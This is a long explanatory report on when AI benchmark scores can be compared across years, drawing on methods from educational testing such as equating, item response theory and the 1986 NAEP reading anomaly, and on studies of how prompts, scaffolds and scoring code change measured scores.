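# When benchmark scores can and cannot be compared across years of AI models

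## What a comparison of scores across years assumes

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to test AI models. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt notes in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that chief executives now also recite their company's MMLU score to shareholders. MMLU is a set of 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions.

People use benchmark scores to rank models released at about the same time and to measure how fast AI is improving over the years. The second use is sound only if much more stays the same between one test and the next than the first requires.

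A single task in a benchmark is an item. A simple item might be "A train leaves at 21:40 and the journey takes 3 hours 35 minutes. When does it arrive?", with "01:15" in the answer key. A grading program that looks for those exact characters will reject the reply "quarter past one in the morning", although it is correct. A model that can work through the sum before answering will probably do better than one that must answer at once. The test conditions are everything about a test run except the model and the items. They include the prompt, the tools, the limit on time or text, the program that picks the answer out of the reply, and the grader. When a model has to act in several steps, they also include the scaffold, which is the code and tools that let it act. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from a network of nine countries and the European Union, uses the term "evaluation protocol"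 for much the same thing as test conditions.

The score is usually the share of items that the model gets right. If it gets 400 out of 500, it scores 80%.

### Three claims of rising strength

The weakest claim is that a newer model B is better than an older model A. Only the order matters, so the two tests may differ a little, as long as the difference is too small to reverse the order. When both models date from about the same time, this is a ranking claim, and it is fairly easy to support by running both on the same items under the same conditions.

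A stronger claim is that B is better by a specific amount. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) repeats two well-known figures of this kind from Stanford's AI Index, which reported one-year gains of 48.9 percentage points on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and 67.3 points on SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks. Such a figure includes the full effect of any difference in how the earlier and later models were tested. If a longer time limit added 10 points to the later models' scores, the reported gain is 10 points too large, even if the later models are clearly better.

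The strongest claim is that progress has sped up. It requires scores from at least three dates, since it compares one gain with another, and a scale on which a gain of a given size means the same at the bottom as at the top. For example, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, higher than the earlier trend for reasoning models would have predicted. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into this single scale. Claims about the size or speed of improvement between dates are trend claims.

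*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports that Anthropic has a safety threshold based on whether AI capabilities are advancing at double the rate expected without significant help from AI, and that Google DeepMind has one based on progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". The paper proposes estimating the normal rate by fitting a trend line to each company's benchmark scores. It argues that a benchmark can be informative here even if it misses some of what matters in real work, because only the rate of change has to be right. This holds for an error that stays the same size, because subtracting one score from another removes it, but an error that grows from year to year becomes part of the measured rate.

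### Where a change in score comes from

It helps to write the change between two dates as a sum:

observed change = real improvement + changed exposure to the test + changed conditions + changed items or grading + chance

Exposure is what the model saw in training. Contamination is the presence of a benchmark's items or answers in the training data, which lets a model recall answers it should work out. A model may also have trained on material that only resembles the test. In the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems essay, Hardt compares this to a weaker student who crammed harder for the exam.

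Drift in test conditions is a change over time in how evaluators run a test, while its name and often its items stay the same. Inspect Evals' guide *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time*, which accompanies a library of benchmark code from the UK government's AI testers, gives an example. In February 2026 the maintainers raised the time limit in their version of MLE-bench, a benchmark of machine-learning competitions, to six minutes per task. If someone tested GPT-4o before the change and GPT-5 after it, some or all of the rise in score could come from the extra time. The guide suggests either running the old model again on the new version or running the new model on the old version.

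A benchmark's items and grading also change, sometimes without a change of name. The testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes a composite index that has had three named versions since 2024. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) reports that the firm also re-based the index at least five other times without renaming it. The median ratio of a model's new score to its old one ranged from 0.56 to 0.88 across re-bases. At those ratios, a model that scored 50 before a re-base would score between 28 and 44 after it.

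In a constructed example of how the sum works, model A scored 55% on a benchmark in 2024, and model B scored 75% in 2026. Between those years, the evaluators lengthened the time limit and the publisher replaced items that had wrong answer keys. B's training data also included the published items. An evaluator tries to undo these changes one at a time. For now, the example leaves out the effect of chance on the scores.

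| Step | Model A | Model B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores as published | 55 | 75 | 20 |
| A runs again under B's time limit | 60 | 75 | 15 |
| A also takes the corrected items | 64 | 75 | 11 |
| Both take 500 new, unpublished items of equal difficulty | 64 | 69 | 5 |

Conditions account for 5 of the 20 points, corrected items for 4 and exposure for 6, which leaves 5 points of real improvement. The weakest claim, that B is the better model, is still true, but the claim that B is better by 20 points overstated the improvement by a factor of four.

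Adding the parts this way is only an approximation, though. The evaluator could instead have run B under the old, shorter time limit. A stronger model may make better use of extra time, so B might lose 8 points where A gained 5, and the share of the difference attributed to conditions would then depend on which model was rerun. The parts also overlap. B needs no extra time for an answer it memorized in training, so a longer limit adds nothing on that item. When the overlaps are large, the order of the steps changes the figures, and ranges would be more honest than single figures.

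A shift in the baseline can also undermine a comparison, because it changes how people interpret a score without changing the score itself. A baseline is the reference people use to interpret a score, such as random guessing, a human group or the previous best model. It shifts when a later comparison uses a different reference under the same label, for example when "human level" means paid volunteers in one year and specialists in another.

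### Why rankings survive errors that sink trends

Suppose that everyone who tests models in a given year makes the same mistake, and that it adds the same amount to every score. In 2024, two models should score 50 and 55, but the shared error adds 3 points, so they score 53 and 58. In 2026, two newer models should score 60 and 66, but the error has grown to 10 points, so they score 70 and 76. Within each year, the ranking and the gap between the two models are still correct. But the best score has risen by 18 points, from 58 to 76, when the real rise was 11. Subtracting one score from another removes the error only if it is the same in both, so the comparison across years includes the 7 points by which the error grew.

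*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) puts this into formulas for AI agents, which are models that act through a scaffold. It splits the variation in results into parts due to the model, the task, the scaffold and the interactions between them. Its formula for how reliably a test ranks models leaves out the scaffold's overall effect, because a scaffold that raises every model's score equally cannot change their order. The formula includes the interaction between model and scaffold, because some models gain more than others from a particular scaffold, and that can reverse a ranking. The scaffold's overall effect cancels out only if the models were tested under the same conditions.

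So a ranking is more reliable than a trend, but it can still be wrong. Exposure may not affect all models equally, since one developer's training data may contain far more test-like material than another's. In *Compass and certificate*, Koyejo treats the order of models and the level of their scores as separate properties that each require their own evidence. Koyejo writes that a benchmark can be "a bad thermometer and a good compass", but adds that saturation and training aimed at the test can distort the order too.

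A shared error that grows by the same amount each year distorts the size of the yearly gains but not the difference between them, so it doesn't affect a claim that progress has sped up. If the error is 0, 4 and 8 points in three successive years, it inflates both gains by 4 points, and the difference between them is still correct. If the error is instead 0, 1 and 8 points, it adds 1 point to the first gain and 7 to the second, which creates 6 points of false acceleration. Checking a claim of acceleration therefore requires knowing how the error changed from year to year as well as its total.

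### What a point is worth

Counting a percentage point the same everywhere on the scale, as this report has done so far, is hard to defend. A model that goes from 50% to 60% cuts its errors by one fifth, from 50 in a hundred to 40, while a model that goes from 90% to 95% halves its errors with a gain of only half as many points.

A common way to allow for this is to use log-odds. For a success rate p, the odds are p/(1−p), the ratio of successes to failures, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio:

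log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

A score of 50% has odds of 1 and log-odds of 0, and a score of 60% has odds of 1.5 and log-odds of about 0.41. At 90% and 95%, the log-odds are about 2.20 and 2.94. Going from 90% to 95% therefore raises the log-odds by about 0.75, nearly twice as much as going from 50% to 60%, although it adds half as many points. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) also puts scores on a stretched scale before measuring progress, on the grounds that a gain of 0.05 at 0.90 differs in kind from a gain of 0.05 at 0.50.

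Whether progress has sped up can depend on the scale used to measure it. If the best score is 80% one year, 90% the next and 96% the year after, the gains in points are 10 and then 6, so progress has slowed. In log-odds, the same scores rise by 0.81 and then 0.98, so progress has sped up. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives chess programs as an example. Their progress has been roughly linear in Elo, the chess rating system, but the same progress is exponential when measured by the odds of beating a player of fixed strength.

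Log-odds are also a convention rather than a natural unit of ability, but they treat the two ends of the scale more sensibly than points do. They stop helping when a benchmark is saturated, meaning that the best models score so near the highest reachable score that the benchmark no longer separates them. No change of scale can recover a difference that the items don't detect. Single benchmarks saturate quickly, which is one reason *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) joins many of them into a common scale.

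### How much is chance

The last term in the sum is the easiest to calculate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items of a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible questions. Another draw would have given a somewhat different score. For a score p on n independent items, each simply right or wrong, the typical size of that variation is the standard error:

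standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

A score of 80% on 500 items has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or about 1.8 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 3.5 points, to either side of the score.

The margin of error widens as the claim gets stronger. The difference between two such scores, from separate draws of items, has a margin of about 5.0 points. A claim that progress has sped up depends on the difference between two gains, which takes three scores to calculate. The middle score is part of both gains and so counts twice, which raises the margin to about 8.6 points.

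In the constructed example, the remaining improvement was 5 points, from 64% to 69% on 500 new items. If the scores are treated as independent, the difference has a margin of error of about 5.8 points, so the whole remaining improvement could be luck. But both models answered the same items, and Miller recommends comparing them question by question, which removes the variation from items that are hard or easy for both. If the correlation between their answers is 0.5, the margin shrinks to about 4.1 points, slightly less than the improvement.

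The formula sometimes understates the error. MGSM, a test of school mathematics, has 2,500 items, but these are 250 questions, each asked in several languages, and a model that fails a question in one language is likely to fail it in others. When Miller allowed for this with real models, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against using the simple formula for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. In the extreme case of a model that gets 30 out of 30 right, the formula gives an error of zero.

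The margin of error on a score also depends on what the score is supposed to describe. *New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, separates accuracy on a benchmark's fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions. The margin for the fixed set is narrower because it excludes the luck of which questions went into the test. It still includes the variation in a model's own answers. According to *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for such comparisons, this variation can make two scores for the same model differ by more than the reported gap between two models. A statement that AI has become better at science is about the wider universe of questions, so it needs the wider margin.

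Adding items reduces only the sampling error. With 50,000 independent items instead of 500, the margin around 80% would fall from 3.5 points to 0.35, but the 15 points that came from exposure, conditions and corrected items in the constructed example would remain.

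## What educational testing has established about measuring change

Exam boards faced this problem long before AI developers did. An admissions test gets new questions for each sitting because old ones leak, but universities still have to compare applicants who took different versions, which testers call forms. If the May form is easier than the October form, the same applicant will score higher in May. Equating adjusts scores for this difference in difficulty. Kolen (2025) explains that after successful equating, applicants can expect the same score whichever form they take. Linking is the broader term for any method that puts scores from different tests on one scale.

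### Three designs for comparing two forms

Easier questions and more able test takers both raise the average score, so a testing program needs a way to tell the two effects apart. *Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (Moses, 2025) describes the main ways to collect data for doing this.

The simplest way to compare the difficulty of two test forms is to give both to the same people. If they average 70 on the old form and 64 on the new one, the new form is about 6 points harder for them. People tire and also learn from practice, so the order of the forms affects their scores. Testers can have half the group take the forms in reverse order.

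A testing program can also assign the two forms at random within one population. The two groups then differ in ability only by chance, so any difference between their average scores that is larger than chance would produce comes from the forms.

Neither method works if last year's pupils took only the old form and this year's take only the new one. For that case, testers include some of the same items, called anchors, in both forms. If this year's pupils score 5 points higher than last year's on the anchors but only 2 points higher on the full form, the new form is roughly 3 points harder. Kolen points out in *Issues in Phasing Out Trend NAEP* that the anchors have to cover the content of the whole test and appear in the same context each time.

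The adjustment can be a different number of points for different test takers. The National Research Council's *Uncommon Measures* (1999) describes equipercentile equating, which matches scores by rank. A score that beats 80% of test takers on one form counts as equal to the score that beats 80% on the other.

### When scores are interchangeable

It is always possible to compute a conversion table between two tests. Whether the table equates them is another matter, and psychometricians, who study the measurement of mental abilities, generally set five requirements:

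- The tests measure the same ability.
- They measure it with the same reliability.
- The conversion works in both directions, so that converting a score and then converting it back returns the original.
- No test taker has a reason to prefer one form to the other.
- The same conversion holds for every group of test takers.

Two forms of an admissions test come close to meeting all five requirements because their publisher builds them to the same detailed specification. A set of multiple-choice questions from 2020 and a set of multi-day software tasks from 2026 do not meet the first requirement. The last requirement is also hard to meet when testing AI models. A score conversion worked out on models that answer immediately may be wrong for models that reason at length first, if the extra reasoning helps more on one test than on the other.

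Tests that don't meet the requirements can still be linked in weaker ways. Calibration puts tests with the same content but different lengths or difficulties on one scale. Projection predicts the score on one test from the score on another, and moderation matches the score distributions of tests that measure different things. These links depend much more on who took the tests and when. An equation that predicts national results well from a state's own test one year may predict them badly a few years later. *Two Watches* (Reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) starts from the fact that state tests and the national assessment can show different trends for the same pupils in the same subject over the same years.

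A scale that joins many AI benchmarks, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, is a link of this weaker kind. It can still be useful. Kolen notes that the publisher of the ACT, a US admissions test, got useful results when it linked its redesigned 1989 exam to the old one. But such a link relies on strong statistical assumptions, and so does any trend line that runs through it.

### The reading scores that fell in 1986

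The best-known failure in this field happened at the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests samples of US pupils to follow changes in achievement. *Future of NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessments* (Haertel, 2016) recounts that estimated reading ability among 17-year-olds fell too steeply between 1984 and 1986 to be credible. Nine-year-olds also appeared to get worse, though by less, while *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988) found a slight improvement among 13-year-olds. The anomaly was apparently the first of its kind in NAEP's 18 years, according to Rothman (1988).

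*NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design* (Rothman, 1988) reported that most members of a 15-person expert panel appointed by the US Education Department blamed the test. NAEP tested pupils 22 days earlier in 1986 than in 1984 and asked them more background questions. The gap between strong and weak pupils also widened, and the panel suspected that the changes had hurt weaker pupils most. If so, adding a constant to every score would not have made the two years' scores comparable. The panel also thought that the 1984 average might have been too high, because school reforms may have led more 17-year-olds to drop out before the test.

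One member, the Harvard reading researcher Jeanne Chall, dissented. She argued that the decline was real and pointed to changes in teaching, such as the shift away from phonics in the early grades. The panel's chairman, Edward Haertel, replied that curricula don't change that fast. His reply was reasonable, but no one could tell from the 1986 data which explanation was right, because the pupils and the test had changed at the same time.

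NAEP therefore ran an experiment in 1988, giving some pupils the 1984 version of the test and others the 1986 version. Suppose, for illustration, that pupils averaged 100 on the old version in 1984 and 90 on the new version in 1986. In 1988, one random group averages 100 on the old version and another averages 92 on the new one. The two groups are equally able, so the new version lowers scores by 8 points. Adding those 8 points back to the 1986 score gives 98, so the real fall was 2 points instead of 10. The calculation assumes that the new version lowered scores by the same amount in 1986 as in 1988.

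Rothman (1990), in *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed*, reported that corrected reading scores fell slightly at all three ages between 1984 and 1986, then returned to the 1984 level in 1988. For 13-year-olds, the correction changed a slight rise into a slight fall. Most of the apparent drop probably occurred because the 1984 questions had moved to other places in the booklets and the items around them had changed. Zwick, Beaton and colleagues (1990), in *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment*, drew the rule that people usually credit to Albert Beaton: "When measuring change, do not change the measure." They also advised NAEP to use new items for long-term trends only after they had appeared in two consecutive assessments.

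Zwick (1992) attributed only part of the drop in 1986 reading scores to the order and context of the items. Some of the drop remained unexplained, and NAEP left the 1986 results out of its 1990 report on reading trends.

Since then, NAEP has assumed that any change to the test might affect its results. Mazzeo and von Davier, in *Review of the Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA) Test Design*, explain that it repeats whole blocks of items intact from one assessment to the next. In their experience, testers can rarely predict the effects of context. When NAEP has to change something, it runs a bridge study, in which random groups take the old and new versions at the same time. In 2004, for example, it stopped using the tape recordings that had paced pupils through its long-term trend test. Haertel reports that the old and new procedures gave results within a few points of each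 other, and the trend line continued.

The 1986 changes were small compared with the new prompts, longer time limits and rebuilt scaffolds that evaluators often introduce between generations of AI models. Evaluators who change all of these at once are left, like the 1988 panel, with several plausible explanations for a difference in scores and no way to choose among them from the scores alone.

A test kept fixed under Beaton's rule can also become outdated. NAEP's long-term trend test still follows reading objectives from 1979–80 and mathematics objectives from 1981–82. NAEP dropped the science trend in 2004, mainly because much of the content was seriously out of date. NAEP's main assessment, which can change with the curriculum, shows somewhat different trends over the same years. A fixed AI benchmark ages in another way, by becoming saturated as models' scores approach the maximum.

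### Separating ability from difficulty

NAEP's scores come from item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models that estimate the ability of test takers and the difficulty of items together. The two-parameter version is:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

P is the probability that a particular test taker gets a particular item right, and exp is the exponential function. θ (theta) is the test taker's ability, and b is the item's difficulty on the same scale, so a test taker whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of getting the item right. The item's discrimination, a, determines how steeply that chance rises with ability. A test taker one unit above the item's difficulty succeeds 73% of the time if a = 1 and 88% of the time if a = 2.

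Rearranging the formula gives ln(P/(1−P)) = a(θ − b). The left side is the log-odds of success, so on an item with a = 1, a one-unit increase in ability raises the log-odds by one unit.

Suppose a test taker with ability 1 takes an easy test, on which every item has difficulty −1 and discrimination 1. The expected score is 88%. On a hard test, with items of difficulty 2 and the same discrimination, it is 27%. Both scores lead to the same ability, which is the log-odds of the score plus the difficulty of the items. The log-odds are about 2 for 88% and about −1 for 27%, so the ability is 2 + (−1) = 1 on the easy test and −1 + 2 = 1 on the hard one. In this sense, the choice of items affects only the precision of an ability estimate.

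This holds only if each item has the same a and b for everyone who takes it, on every date. The items must also measure a single ability, and the answers must be independent of one another once that ability is taken into account. IRT assumes these conditions but cannot make them true. In 1986, NAEP's items had in effect become harder because of their position in the booklets, and the analysis counted the extra difficulty as lower ability. IRT also cannot equate tests that differ greatly in content, difficulty or reliability, although some practitioners have hoped it could.

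IRT doesn't settle whether progress has sped up either, because the unit of θ depends on the choice of formula. A formula that stretched the upper end of the scale, with the curves redrawn to match, would fit the same answers equally well and could show acceleration where the original formula showed steady progress. According to a 1968 textbook that Moses quotes, a scale's units can always be made equal by definition, and the test of a scale is how useful it is.

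### When the anchors move

The zero point of an IRT scale is arbitrary too. Testers often set it at the average ability of the group they are analyzing, so two separate analyses have two zero points, and testers need the anchors to line them up.

Suppose a set of anchor items has an average difficulty of 0.5 on the old scale and −0.3 on the new one. The items are the same, so the difference must come from the zero points:

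shift = 0.5 − (−0.3) = 0.8

Adding 0.8 to an ability on the new scale converts it to the old scale. The later group averaged 0 on its own scale, so it averages 0.8 on the old one, an apparent improvement of 0.8. On a typical anchor item with a = 1, an average member's chance of success rose from 38% in the earlier group to 57% in the later group.

Now suppose the answers had leaked, making the anchors 0.4 easier for the later group. Without the leak, their average difficulty on the new scale would have been 0.1, and the shift would have been 0.4. The calculation overstates the later group's ability by 0.4, half of the apparent improvement. The shift applies to every score on the new test, so the error isn't limited to the leaked items.

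Test items can become easier without being leaked. Kolen gives the example of a NAEP science question about acid rain, which appeared in four assessments between 1978 and 1988. Pupils got better at answering it, presumably because acid rain was in the news rather than because they knew more science. In 1994, NAEP found that 3 of its 195 long-term reading items were working differently from before and treated them as new items.

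Such checks compare each anchor with the others. If 5 of 20 anchors become 1.6 easier while the other 15 stay the same, the average difficulty falls by 0.4, but the 5 stand out and testers can remove them. If all 20 become 0.4 easier, none stands out. The answers look exactly as they would if the later group were 0.4 more able, so testers cannot tell the two apart by any statistical analysis of the anchors. This second case is more worrying for AI, because publishing a benchmark exposes all of its items at once.

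The choice of anchors also adds error, even when nothing has leaked. Items become slightly easier or harder for many reasons, so another set of anchors would have given a slightly different shift. If the changes in difficulty have a standard deviation of 0.5 across items, the shift from 25 independent anchors has a standard error of 0.5/√25, or 0.1. Using more anchors reduces this error, but testing more people doesn't. The OECD also reduced it in the 2018 round of PISA, its international test of 15-year-olds, by assuming that repeated items had the same characteristics as in 2015 unless there was sufficient evidence against it.

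### Language models as test takers

The statistical methods used for exams assume many test takers, drawn more or less at random from a population. Rothman reported in 1988 that the plan for NAEP's next national assessment called for a sample of 90,000 students. Studies of AI models often have only about a hundred models. Many of these are variants of one another or were trained on much the same text, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Ten variants of one model therefore provide less information about an item's difficulty than ten unrelated models would. Studies are also limited to the models that developers chose to build and release, which are not a sample from any larger population.

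Even so, IRT works fairly well on language models when the comparison is narrow. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) used the answers of 102 models to estimate the difficulty and discrimination of every item in six benchmarks, then tested six other models at 61 to 94 points each during training. Its method, Fluid Benchmarking, gives each model the items that are most informative about its current level. Among equally discriminating items, these are the ones the model has about a 50% chance of getting right.

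With only 10 items per benchmark, the new method predicted a model's rank on a related benchmark with an average error of 10.1 places, compared with 20.0 for an earlier method of selecting items. The correlation between the order of the training points and the order of the scores rose from 0.48 to 0.76. This second result is relevant to trends because a model normally improves during training, so the right order is roughly known. But it concerns the direction of change within one training run, and provides little evidence about whether a given gain in θ means the same in 2023 as in 2026. Fitting one ability across all six benchmarks gave worse results, so the method uses a separate scale for each.

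To find out whether items keep their characteristics across groups of models or conditions, testers study differential item functioning. An item functions differently if it is harder for one group than for another of the same ability. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) examined this with translated tests in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* They gave the 250 school mathematics questions of MGSM to 102 models in 11 languages, and a translated version of MMLU to 103 models in 7 languages.

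Agreement between languages on the order of MGSM items was 0.53 for difficulty and only 0.19 for discrimination, on a scale from 0 to 1 where 1 means the order is the same in every language. Some items kept nearly the same rank in every language, while others moved across much of the list. The researchers used the most stable quarter of the items as anchors, tested the rest for shifts, and traced the instability to particular items.

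Rankings were much more stable. For models left out of the fitting, the ranking on half of the items, chosen by difficulty alone, had a correlation of 0.97 with the ranking on all of MGSM. So item difficulties can shift considerably without undermining a claim about rankings, but a claim about trends that uses a few of those items as anchors is more vulnerable to these shifts.

The same procedure could compare models from 2024 and 2026 instead of English and Swahili. It would find individual items that had leaked or gone out of date. But Dhar and colleagues remove any overall difference between languages before they look for shifts, which is right for comparing languages. Between two years, that step would also remove the effect of a leak that affected all items equally.

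### The stored model as an anchor

AI evaluators can use the simplest of the three designs, in which the same test taker takes both forms, across any number of years by running an old model on new items. A stored model's weights, the numbers set during training, don't change between tests, and the model doesn't tire or learn from practice as long as each item starts a fresh session. Exam boards lack this advantage because a pupil tested in 1984 would not still read at the same level in 1988.

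This reverses the anchor link. The evaluator assumes that the old model is as able as before, rather than that the old items are as hard as before, and uses the model's answers to work out how hard the new items are. If the new items are unpublished, leaked answers to the old ones no longer matter.

The blogger datamager tried a version of this on four successive editions of the Artificial Analysis index, using whole benchmarks in place of exam items. The scale is tied to past models, with OpenAI's o1 fixed at 1200. The method guarantees that adding new benchmarks leaves old scores unchanged, so the unchanged scores are not evidence of accuracy. A better check was to measure old models again with new benchmarks. Their scores stayed within 1%, while the index's published scores moved by 30% on average with the same change of edition. The check shows that the scale is stable for old models,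 but not whether a newer model's score is partly due to training on the test.

An anchor model must also be able to solve some of the new items. Under the IRT formula, the information an item gives about a test taker is a²P(1 − P). This is 0.25 for an item with a = 1 that matches the model's ability. On an item four units harder, the model succeeds less than 2% of the time and the information falls to about 0.018, so the evaluator needs about 14 such items to learn as much as from one well-matched item. If a 2022 model fails every task in a 2026 benchmark, the evaluator learns only that the tasks are hard for it.

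Evaluators can get around this with a chain of models, each overlapping in ability with the next. Errors accumulate along the chain. If each link has an independent standard error of 0.1, a chain of four links has a standard error of 0.2. The chain also breaks if a developer withdraws a model or changes it without renaming it, so models with downloadable weights make safer anchors. Even if evaluators store a model, the test conditions can differ between the old run and the new one.

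## Experiments that keep the model and change the test conditions

To measure how much test conditions matter, researchers give one model the same items under several sets of conditions. Any difference in score beyond chance then comes from the conditions. Even a trend measured under fixed conditions can be wrong, because the conditions may suit newer models better than older ones.

### Prompt format and answer extraction

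The early studies found that tiny changes in test conditions could have large effects on scores. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the layout of prompts, such as spacing, punctuation and capital letters, and tried ten layouts on each of 53 tasks. The median gap between a model's scores with its best and worst layouts was 7.5 points. The largest gap, for Meta's LLaMA-2-13B, was 76 points. A layout that suited one model often did not suit another. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B beat the other by at least 2 points with one layout, there was a 14% chance that the result reversed, also by at least 2 points, with a different layout.

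In the same year, users noticed that Meta's LLaMA-65B scored far lower on MMLU on a public leaderboard than in Meta's paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the gap to the scoring code. Three programs used the same questions but scored the answers differently. The original program compared the probabilities of only the letters A, B, C and D as the model's next output. Stanford's HELM gave credit only if the correct letter was the most probable of all possible outputs. The leaderboard's program, the Harness, compared the probabilities of the full answer texts.

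| Model | Original | HELM | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

LLaMA-65B, released about a year after GPT-NeoX-20B, scores 37 points higher than it with the original program but less than 16 points higher with the Harness. LLaMA-65B also scores below Falcon-40B with the Harness.

Later work suggests that much of this sensitivity comes from how answers are scored. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompts each. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Google's Gemma-2 scored from 25% to 90% when a program compared the probabilities of the options, with a standard deviation across prompts of 28 points. The standard deviation fell to 0.5 points when a second language model judged whether Gemma-2's written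 answers matched the key. When people checked a sample of questions under all 12 prompts, they still found that 27% of the questions were answered correctly under some prompts and incorrectly under others, but these differences mostly cancel out in an average.

*There Is No Neutral Harness* (Parupudi, 2026) found that newer open models are still sensitive to test conditions. The study gave 12 models the same 3,679 multiple-choice items under 26 combinations of option order, prompt format and scoring method. One model, gemma4-31b, scored between 31% and 89% depending on the combination. On average, a model was correct under every option order for 60% of items, under every prompt format for 40%, and under every scoring method for 31%. The study's records do not separate wrong answers from answers the program could not read. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) did separate them, in 140,000 answers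 from four models, and found that whether the program could read the answers explained much of the difference in accuracy between output formats.

Unreadable answers can push a score below chance. On GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, guessing gives 25%, but Epoch AI measured 15% for Yi-34B-Chat because the model often failed to write its answer in the required form. A successor that improved only at writing "Answer: C" correctly could gain 10 points without any improvement in science. Format requirements can also affect equally accurate models differently. In *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both solved about 89% of a set of hard mathematics problems when writing freely, but their scores diverged sharply under format constraints.

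Scores seem to vary much less for models that reason before answering. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight such models 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test with three different prompts, one of which limited the answer to a single letter. No model's score varied by more than 1.5 points. The strongest models scored about 98%, which left little room for variation, but the scores of two small models, at around 60%, were nearly as stable. Epoch AI varied the prompt and sampling settings for OpenAI's gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond and got scores from 74% to 80%. That benchmark has only 198 questions, and repeated runs of a single setup differed by about as much.

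In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) added typos, stray spaces and similar noise to six multiple-choice benchmarks. The most harmful of these word-level changes lowered GPT-5's scores by an average of 9.3 points and Claude Opus 4.5's by an average of 6.5. But GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, and evaluators don't normally put typos in their prompts, so the drops measure robustness more than the likely error in a published score. For clean prompts, the evidence suggests that the format penalty has shrunk as models learned to follow instructions and to reason. Some of the apparent growth in knowledge on multiple-choice benchmarks from 2023 to 2026 probably comes from that shrinkage.

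### Scaffolds

Test conditions affect the scores of agents more than those of models that only answer questions. Epoch AI found that changing the scaffold moves scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software repairs, by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. These are probably percentage points. In an earlier Epoch review, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) wrote that a good scaffold adds "up to 20%". They based that figure on rises from 62.3% to 70.2% for Claude 3.7, from 23% to 33.2% for GPT-4o and from 33% to 57.6% for DeepSeek's R1-0528. The last two are relative rises of 44% and 75%, so the 20% makes sense only as a rough number of percentage points.

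Epoch measured 33% for R1, while DeepSeek reported 57.6% with a different scaffold. Brand and Denain noticed that some models often failed to call the tools in Epoch's scaffold, and a single failure could make a model fail the whole task. A model can therefore score low because it cannot operate the tools, even if it is good at repairing software.

The effect persists in newer models. On MBABench 2.0, a set of 101 spreadsheet tasks in finance, Snorkel AI lists OpenAI's Astra at 15.8% in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and at 7.9% in ChatGPT. On CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers, a Princeton leaderboard's *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* page lists the model at 33% in one general scaffold and 42% in another called CORE-Agent. The leaderboard's *Claude Code* page lists the same model at 78% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

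Claude Code is not better everywhere, however. METR (2026), a research organization that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, compared Claude Code and Codex with its own default scaffolds, one of which simply lets the model act, see the result and act again. Neither product beat the defaults for Opus 4.5 or GPT-5. The gain from a better scaffold depends on the model and the tasks, so researchers cannot correct an old score by adding a standard number of points.

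An environment can also let an agent look up the answer. Many coding benchmarks use old bugs from public projects, and the fixes are in the projects' later history or on the web. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, hid the history and blocked most network access. Claude Opus 4.6's score on SWE-bench Multilingual fell by less than 1 point, while the newer Opus 4.8 Max's fell by 9.1. Access to the history and the network had therefore added at least 8 points to the apparent gain between the two models, even though both had taken the test under identical conditions. Some of the drop may come from blocking legitimate uses of the network, such as reading documentation.

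### Thinking time, attempts and machines

One test condition for a reasoning model is how long it may think. When Ku switched thinking off for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, accuracy fell by up to 8 points, mostly on logical reasoning. Once thinking is on, paying for more of it may add little. On a benchmark of long coding projects with 196 steps, Snorkel AI lists GPT-6 Astra at 16.33% with very high effort, at $3.87 per step, and 14.80% with medium effort, at $1.33 per step. The difference is only three steps, which could easily be due to chance, and the two runs also used different versions of Codex. Evaluators can't always hold effort constant, because some agent programs set it themselves, according to Epoch AI.

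The number of attempts matters most when one success is enough. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent try, its chance of at least one success in k tries is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

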